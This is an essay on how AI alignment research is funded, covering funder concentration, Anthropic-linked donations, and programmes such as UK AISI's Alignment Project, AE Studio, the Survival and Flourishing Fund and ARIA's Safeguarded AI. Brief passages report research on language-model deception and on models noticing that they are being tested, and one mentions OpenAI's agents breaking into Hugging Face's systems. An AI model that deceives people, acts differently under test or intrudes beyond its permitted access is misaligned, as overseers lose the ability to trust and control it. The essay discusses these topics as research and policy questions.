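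The calculations also depend on each funder having money to spare. If three funders divide one fixed budget, every additional project they support displaces another.

### Sharing information without copying one another

The adviser takes the unilateralist's curse seriously, but argues that it counts against having hundreds of funders, not a handful, and he expects fewer than 15 large ones. If they share information, they can warn one another about dangerous projects, whereas a lone funder has no peer to dissuade it from a mistake.

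Funders who share their assessments can keep the benefit of independence or lose it, depending on how they use what they learn. One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for each funder to follow the majority. If three funders judge a project separately and support it only when at least two approve, a harmful project's chance of being funded falls to 0.7 per cent. But a sound, unusual project's chance falls to 22 per cent, which is lower than with a single funder. Majority rule would protect the field from dangerous projects, but it would also exclude most minority approaches.

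Sharing only warnings works better. Suppose each funder decides alone, then asks the others whether they know of any specific danger. If these warnings stop 80 per cent of the harmful projects and wrongly stop 10 per cent of the sound ones, most of the benefit remains.

| Arrangement | Chance for a sound, unusual project | Chance for a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, or three that think alike | 30% | 5% |
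| Three independent funders, any of which can act | 66% | 14% |
| Three funders, at least two of which must approve | 22% | 0.7% |
| Three independent funders that share only warnings | 59% | 3% |

The last row depends on invented rates, and real warnings could be much less accurate. A funder might call an idea dangerous when it only finds the idea strange. Still, the adviser's reply can work if funders reach their own verdicts first, as the Event Horizon Telescope's teams did with their images, and then discuss only possible harm. If funders discuss a project's general merits before deciding, they will probably form similar opinions, and three funders will be little better than one.

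Having several funders doesn't guarantee a range of opinions either. According to the bulletin, roughly 110 staff work on AI safety across its eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. New funders that want experienced people will often have to hire them from there. One solution is to recruit from outside the field, for example among the many aid professionals who have recently lost their jobs. They would need time to learn the science but would be less likely to share the field's assumptions.

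### The money from AI companies

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three charitable commitments that depend on those shares.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
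| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The first two figures use the share price on 23 November, and the third uses the slightly lower price of the initial offering. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and it is revocable according to the company's filing. Its value also changes quickly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gave a much lower figure a month earlier, based on the last private share price.

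Even a small share of this money would greatly increase alignment funding. If 1 per cent of the $144 billion from the fund and the employees went to outside AI safety work over ten years, it would provide $144 million a year, about as much as all funders except Coefficient Giving gave combined in 2025. Ten per cent would provide $1.44 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

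Much of the money may go to causes other than alignment, though. Anthropic suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might donate large sums to traditional non-profits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers who lose jobs to AI. It describes safety research as work for the company itself. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His estimate covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares.

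Anthropic's employees are the most promising source of more independent funding. About half of the company's 5,300 staff take part in its donation programme, so more than 2,000 people could each decide where some of the money goes. Many understand the research well enough to judge it themselves, but they have demanding jobs, and most will probably ask someone for advice. If each of them follows one of the same three advisers, the field gets only about three independent judgements.

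Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that a tiny number of advisers is holding them back. It is a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, which has reason to stress the shortage. But Hazell's account of its technical team supports the claim. When the team tripled in size, its grants more than tripled and the expected benefit per dollar stayed about the same, so the team had previously been limited by a lack of staff to find good projects rather than a lack of good projects.

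Donors who can't find advice may put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax benefit but never have to pay anything out. Handing the money to Coefficient Giving would at least get it spent, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes the organisation as well placed to handle it. Berger said in July that the organisation might grow a lot, but he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

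Donors with separate advisers could still run out of money at the same time. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. Anthropic's founders and employees would also be giving away Anthropic shares. When the share price fell by 8.5 per cent on its second day of trading, all these holdings lost value. An effective number calculated from grants doesn't capture this risk, because funders that decide independently may still depend on one asset.

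Money from AI companies could also affect which safety work gets support. Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Donors who own the shares may also prefer research that helps their employer over work that could restrict it. Employees disagree about safety, and some may deliberately fund their employer's critics, so this bias is a reasonable worry but has not been established. For alignment research, the more likely problem is that donors who work on language models will mostly favour approaches designed for language models.

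### What had changed by December 2026

The clearest effect so far is that Coefficient Giving has grown. It says it is expanding partly to prepare for a possible wave of new donations, because organisations need time to hire before they can use more money well. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

It has also simplified its approval process. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation. Fewer approvals may help unusual projects, because one sceptic in a long chain can no longer block them. A project still has to interest the investigator who first looks at it.

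The same preparation is visible in global health. In July Coefficient Giving, a large, established grantmaker, raised its 2026 commitment to another, the charity evaluator GiveWell, from $175 million to $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that both organisations have lowered their thresholds for funding.

Donations from AI wealth have so far gone mostly to causes other than alignment research. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a campaign for farm animals. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, $150 million for fellowships that help non-profits use AI, and $200 million for work on AI and jobs. It has also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but none of these gifts funds outside alignment research.

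The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of its three main programmes, alongside life sciences. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the foundation's first life sciences programme focuses on Alzheimer's disease. By the bulletin's estimate, the foundation will still be the third-largest AI safety funder of 2026, with two staff to direct about $250 million.

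Most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. New funders therefore have only a few months to hire evaluators before many of these employees start looking for advice on where to donate.

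## Programmes that fund neglected alignment approaches

Several programmes already support minority approaches, so donors with new money don't have to invent a way of doing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recruits researchers from other disciplines. AE Studio, an American software company, pays its own staff to try ideas that others have passed over. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several people separately decide how to divide one donor's money. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, put £59 million into a single alternative to mainstream alignment work.

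### Recruiting from other fields

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI focused on research areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". It sorted its research questions by academic discipline so that an economist, for example, could go straight to the ones economists might answer. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), UK AISI appealed to researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

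The sum was large for the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million, or roughly £9 million. (The funder's own total for 2024 is far larger, but it also covers security work and training.)

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its plan with help from UK AISI before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice. Sixty projects won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the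 total.

The table sorts eight of the projects into the groups that Arb Research used for the whole field. Three descriptions come from UK AISI's announcement, two from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, two from the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026), and one from the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen.

| Project | Closest group in Arb Research's scheme |
|---|---|
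| "Scientist AI", in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Systems designed to be safe from the start |
| The economics of incentives and memory in AI systems | Multi-agent work |
| A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment | Theory |
| A training method with more predictable results | None fits well |
| What data would capture people's honest preferences | Black-box work |
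| Correcting models that pick up bad behaviour | Black-box work |
| Estimating how often very rare failures occur | Evaluations |
| Whether models notice that someone is testing them | Evaluations |

Three of the eight projects belong to groups that produced only 18 per cent of the field's outputs in Arb Research's count. None is mainly about interpretability, which accounted for 26 per cent. The programme therefore looks somewhat different from the mainstream, but eight projects are weak evidence. Eight projects drawn at random from the mainstream mix would include no interpretability about 9 per cent of the time, and institutions may publicise their most unusual work.

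The programme's researchers may differ more from the mainstream than its topics do. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist, helped develop a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With ordinary methods, developers can't easily predict which solution training will reach. Bei Jiang is borrowing statistical tools from fields that deal with rare events. These researchers didn't learn their assumptions from the alignment field, so they are less likely to make the mistakes its members have in common.

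Other grants went to people who already worked on AI safety. The ELLIS Institute's award will pay five researchers for two years to study test awareness, which Anthropic also studies. One of the programme's early products, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), examines the use of an extra stage of training between a model's initial training and its final adjustments. OpenAI's researchers had written about this method in March, and Coefficient Giving also helped pay for the paper. Testing a popular method critically is worthwhile, but it isn't neglected in the way that the economics of AI memory is.

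When the British government announced the first awards in February 2026, it promised a second round (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026), and UK AISI expected to take applications in the summer. That round hasn't happened. UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

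An interruption like this is harder on newcomers than on established safety researchers. An economist who has spent two years on alignment has fewer other funders for a third year, and can easily go back to economics. If many newcomers return to their old fields, the programme will have funded some papers without enlarging the field of alignment.

### A company that picks its own neglected ideas

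AE Studio, a company with about 150 staff, published its plan for alignment research in December 2023. It had previously spent its consulting profits on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain. AE Studio argued that researchers had properly explored only a small part of the possible approaches to alignment. The dominant agendas might therefore be stuck at a local maximum, like the scientists on low peaks in Jingyi Wu's models. The company proposed to try many neglected ideas at once.

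An idea qualified if it had a reasonable chance of helping, others hadn't explored it enough, and AE Studio could contribute something useful. The company asked established researchers to criticise its list and planned prizes for outsiders' suggestions. It was also considering a computer analysis of alignment writing to find topics that few people worked on.

The resulting ten ideas partly reflected what the company could do. Three used brain-computer interfaces, for example to improve human researchers' abilities or to turn brain signals into feedback for training a model. Four others (recruiting people, starting safety businesses, lending engineers to alignment researchers and lobbying governments) weren't research approaches. Another would have brought neuroscientists into mechanistic interpretability, which was already popular. AE Studio called the list its first best guesses and admitted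 that many might be wrong.

The idea it developed furthest draws on self-other overlap, a term from empathy research for the degree to which a mind represents itself and others in the same way. To increase this overlap in a language model, researchers can give the model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about itself and one about somebody else, and train it to process the two more similarly. The reasoning is that a deceiver has to keep what it knows separate from what it wants the other person to believe, which should be harder for a model that represents itself and others similarly.

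AE Studio's researchers later reported that such training made language models much less likely to deceive in simple role-play scenarios. This is promising, but a model may learn to answer one kind of question honestly without becoming honest in general. The model also needs to distinguish itself from others for ordinary purposes, such as remembering that a user doesn't know what it has just read. A convincing test would use unfamiliar situations in which lying helps the model reach a goal, and check that the model keeps its other abilities. The result would be stronger evidence if an independent team ran the test.

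AE Studio pays for its research out of profits, so no outside panel can veto an idea, much as private donors kept Rachael Neve's Alzheimer's laboratory open. The drawback is that no outside panel screens out bad ideas. But outsiders had already judged some of the studio's work favourably. Two of its engineers with no background in alignment won a best-paper award at a 2022 safety workshop for a way of studying prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads.

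### Letting several people allocate separately

Jaan Tallinn supplies the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, but other people advise on how to divide it. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve such "recommenders". Six considered applications in general, three concentrated on freedom and three on fairness. Each estimated how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the grant grew. Tallinn did the same for the recommenders, according to how much money he would trust each of them with, and software then calculated the grants.

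A small example shows why it matters that recommenders allocate separately. Suppose three recommenders have $1 million each and score the value of each successive million given to two projects as follows.

| | Project A, first million | Project A, second million | Project A, third million | Project B, first million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Recommender 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
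| Recommender 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

A committee that follows the average score will give all $3 million to Project A, because A's third million scores 4.0 points and B's first scores 3.3. If the recommenders spend separately, the first two fund A and the third funds B. This split has a slightly lower average score, so it is better only if Recommender 3 knows something the others don't, or if everyone would learn something from trying B.

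The 2025 round shows a similar pattern. The fund included a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's scores, and it recommended $676,000 for FAR.AI, which has many backers, but nothing for MIRI or PIBBSS, a group that applies ideas from biology and social science to AI. The three freedom recommenders gave MIRI about $1.6 million and PIBBSS $1 million, while the six general recommenders gave the two groups only $58,000 in total.

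These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The simulated recommender may have given MIRI nothing because the freedom recommenders had already met its needs. Two of the six general recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, so they may have had to stay out of that decision. MIRI also now does advocacy, so its grant wasn't for alignment research.

A single enthusiastic recommender also can't always get a project funded. Nearly all of PIBBSS's money and about $1.4 million of MIRI's was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. The fund uses these pledges partly to attract other donors, but they favour groups that already have some outside support over the most neglected researchers, who have the least.

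Tallinn still has a great deal of influence. The fund had expected the freedom recommenders to allocate between $2 million and $4 million, but they ended up with $14 million, or $4.7 million each. The general recommenders had about $2.5 million each and the fairness recommenders $0.6 million. The recommenders also discuss applications and revise their scores, which may make their opinions more alike. But the fund changes its recommenders every round, so a rejected applicant can get a fresh judgement.

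The process has supported some very small research agendas. Six recipients who work on the mathematics of agents and goals, including John Wentworth, got a total of about $1.7 million, or a twentieth of the round's $34.3 million. Much of the round went to policy and biosecurity. Grants of this size still matter because so few researchers work on the subject.

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million and its own recommenders. The fund wanted to support kinds of organisation that its earlier rounds may have missed. Most of this widens the range of causes rather than the range of alignment approaches. The exception is research on enhancing human intelligence, which resembles one of AE Studio's ideas. The fund hopes this research will help people keep pace with AI.

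### Backing one rival heavily

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 with the idea that people might use a powerful AI safely without trusting it. Most alignment researchers try to give AIs good aims or detect bad ones. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, instead wanted to build a "gatekeeper" around the AI. If an AI proposed a way of running an electricity grid, for instance, the gatekeeper would check the plan against a mathematical model of the grid and allow it only with a proof that the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit.

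ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for one organisation to do all the programme's machine-learning research. ARIA had already paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, but ARIA then cancelled the grant.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He concluded that commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. When he told a colleague that he would probably choose none of the applicants, the colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

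Nora Ammann, who has since become director, gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. ARIA had hoped to persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, but now thinks they are less likely to agree in time. The agency moved the £18 million to tools that help AI systems write and check mathematical proofs. It now wants to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build software with provable security properties in eight-week stages, while another team attacks the results. The programme ends in 2027.

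Cancelling the grant was probably sensible if Dalrymple was right about commercial models, because a public agency gains little by paying for what companies will build anyway. But ARIA dropped its larger aim because of a forecast about AI progress and a judgement about international politics, before anyone had tested a gatekeeper on the kind of system it was meant for. Neither reason is evidence that the approach fails, and somebody could still revive it, perhaps at lower cost with the new tools.

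The new plan also depends more on mainstream alignment than the old one appeared to. A small, trusted program can check a proof even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable. But people still have to decide what to prove, and an unreliable AI could lead them to choose the wrong thing. Ammann lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as models improve, because the answer affects how much AI can help. If those methods fail, the programme will suffer too, although it began as insurance against their failure.

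### How the designs compare

Most alignment researchers would agree that all four programmes try to widen the field, but very different people decide what each programme funds.

| Programme | Who decides | Money | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a board | £27 million for 60 projects | Brought in some outsiders; no second round |
| AE Studio | The company itself | Consulting profits | Tested self-other overlap in language models |
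| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Twelve recommenders and one donor | $34 million across several causes in 2025 | Supported groups that the average score would have left out |
| Safeguarded AI | A programme director | £59 million | Changed its aim before testing a gatekeeper |

None of the four programmes reserves a fixed share of an alignment budget for minority approaches, as Wu and O'Connor recommend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest with its separate budgets, but these go to themes such as freedom. A reserved share would protect neglected work when a mainstream agenda becomes fashionable, but the funder would have to keep deciding what counts as neglected.

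Recruiting outsiders avoids part of that difficulty, because a funder can more easily check whether someone has worked on alignment than whether an idea is neglected. It suits questions that newcomers can tackle with their existing skills, such as the economic and mathematical ones. But newcomers may spend a grant rediscovering what the field already knows, which is a good reason to give them advisers.

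Independent budgets work best when good judges disagree strongly about a project. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* describes an even simpler version, in which one person chooses every grantee for a single agenda, building AI that accepts correction. That person publishes the reasons for each grant and admits that companies might use the results to make models merely look correctable. Publishing the reasons lets others challenge a judgement without being able to veto it. Both versions still depend on people applying.

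Of these designs, only a heavy bet on one approach can fund work that needs many people or a lot of computing power. It also lets a funder change course quickly, as ARIA did after a few conversations. But the whole programme depends on one director's view of the future, and Dalrymple's forecast of AI progress proved wrong within about two years.

### The case against funding neglected work

Many approaches are neglected because they are weak, so a programme that looks for unpopular ideas will collect many that researchers have already considered and dropped, along with a few that nobody has tried. Such a programme can still be worthwhile. If a successful new approach were worth as much to the field as £100 million of ordinary research, a £450,000 grant would break even with about a 1 in 220 chance of producing one. However, no reviewer can tell a 1 in 200 chance from a 1 in 20,000 chance,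 so this argument could justify almost any grant.

A better filter is to ask why others have left an idea alone. AE Studio, which works on empathy and other social instincts, suggested that researchers had neglected the subject because they wrongly thought such work assumed that AI would resemble a brain, and because the field's mathematicians and computer scientists knew little neuroscience. Both explanations are plausible, though a few people, including Steven Byrnes, were already working on the subject. A funder has reason to investigate if an applicant says that nobody has the right background, but not if the applicant says only that the idea is unusual.

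In May 2026 a critic of AI safety's grantmakers argued almost the opposite, that their filters are already too strict. When money is plentiful, the critic wrote, overlooking good work is a bigger danger than paying for bad work. Grantmakers have to defend their decisions, so they prefer projects that an applicant can specify in advance and a reviewer can compare with others. This favours attempts to control or monitor AI over projects whose value emerges only as they go along, such as training a model to develop something like care for people. Each refusal may be reasonable, but together they exclude whole kinds of work.

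The critic is right about the incentive. UK AISI, for example, tests proposals for feasibility and actionability, which are easier to show with a familiar method. It partly makes up for this by giving shortlisted teams four weeks of help, but only after they have passed the first test. The critic's main example is less persuasive, because that unusual project found a wealthy backer and its organisers measured its success in quite ordinary ways. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The resulting model was as capable as one that followed Anthropic's own principles, and less biased.

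Neglected work isn't always hard to specify. The critic lists formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, among the approaches that grantmakers favour, yet ARIA based its bet on a minority approach on it. The critic's most useful proposal is for funders to decide how to judge a project when they award the money, not when they invite applications. Applicants could then describe work that doesn't fit a standard form, and the funder could still recognise failure. The critic also suggests reviewing projects after six to twelve months, which is reasonable for an experiment on a language model but too soon for most theoretical work.

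Rewarding novelty also encourages people to exaggerate it, and alignment researchers could easily describe ordinary work as neglected. Funders can reduce this by checking how many researchers and how much money an approach already has, rather than relying on the label. That takes some effort, because applicants also choose how narrowly to define their approach. Interpretability is crowded, for example, but interpretability for one unusual type of network may have a single researcher. Funders should therefore ask whether the approach would still work if the leading one failed.

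The objection that small grants rarely lead to a fair test is harder to answer. Amii's two projects get $165,000 each for a year, with the option of a second year. That may be enough to test a mathematical idea or experiment on an existing model, but not to train a large model of a new design. A disappointing result could then make a good approach look worse than it is. The Canadian neural-network programme also made small grants, but its researchers needed little equipment.

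One answer is to make the grants in stages. With £27 million, a funder could give 60 teams £100,000 each and still have £21 million for a second stage, enough for four grants of £5 million. The average grant would be no larger, but four approaches would get enough money for a serious test. Some theoretical work might need only the first grant, and some approaches would need much more than £5 million. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

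### What would show that a programme works

Paper counts would be a poor measure of any of these programmes, because most funded researchers would have published something anyway. UK AISI could instead compare the teams that the Alignment Project funded with the 41 that it shortlisted and then rejected, by checking how many people in each group are still working on alignment two years after the decision. If 60 per cent of the funded group and 30 per cent of the rejected group were, the comparison would have a more than 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The groups are far too small to compare the number of breakthroughs.

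The comparison would be fairest between teams that scored just above and just below the cut-off, since the strongest applicants might have stayed in the field without a grant. It would also need to separate newcomers from people who already worked on AI safety, because a programme that only keeps existing specialists employed may be useful but doesn't widen the field.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund could use its own data to test whether giving recommenders separate budgets works. It could compare grants that one recommender loved and the others disliked with grants that everyone thought fairly good. After five years, judges who don't know which grants are which could assess each project's findings and whether anyone else used them. If the disputed grants produced more failures but also more of the best results, that would support separate budgets. If they did worse throughout, the fund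 should give more weight to the average score. The fund already publishes how much each group of recommenders gave, but the test would need their individual scores.

For a large bet like ARIA's, the most useful record is a list of predictions made at the start. The director would write down what the approach should achieve by certain dates, and which results would count against it. If the plan later changed, people could use these predictions to judge whether the approach had failed, succeeded or never been tested. AE Studio could do the same for each of its ideas, and publish the ones it abandons with the reasons. Other researchers could then avoid repeating its failures, or notice that it gave up on an idea too soon.
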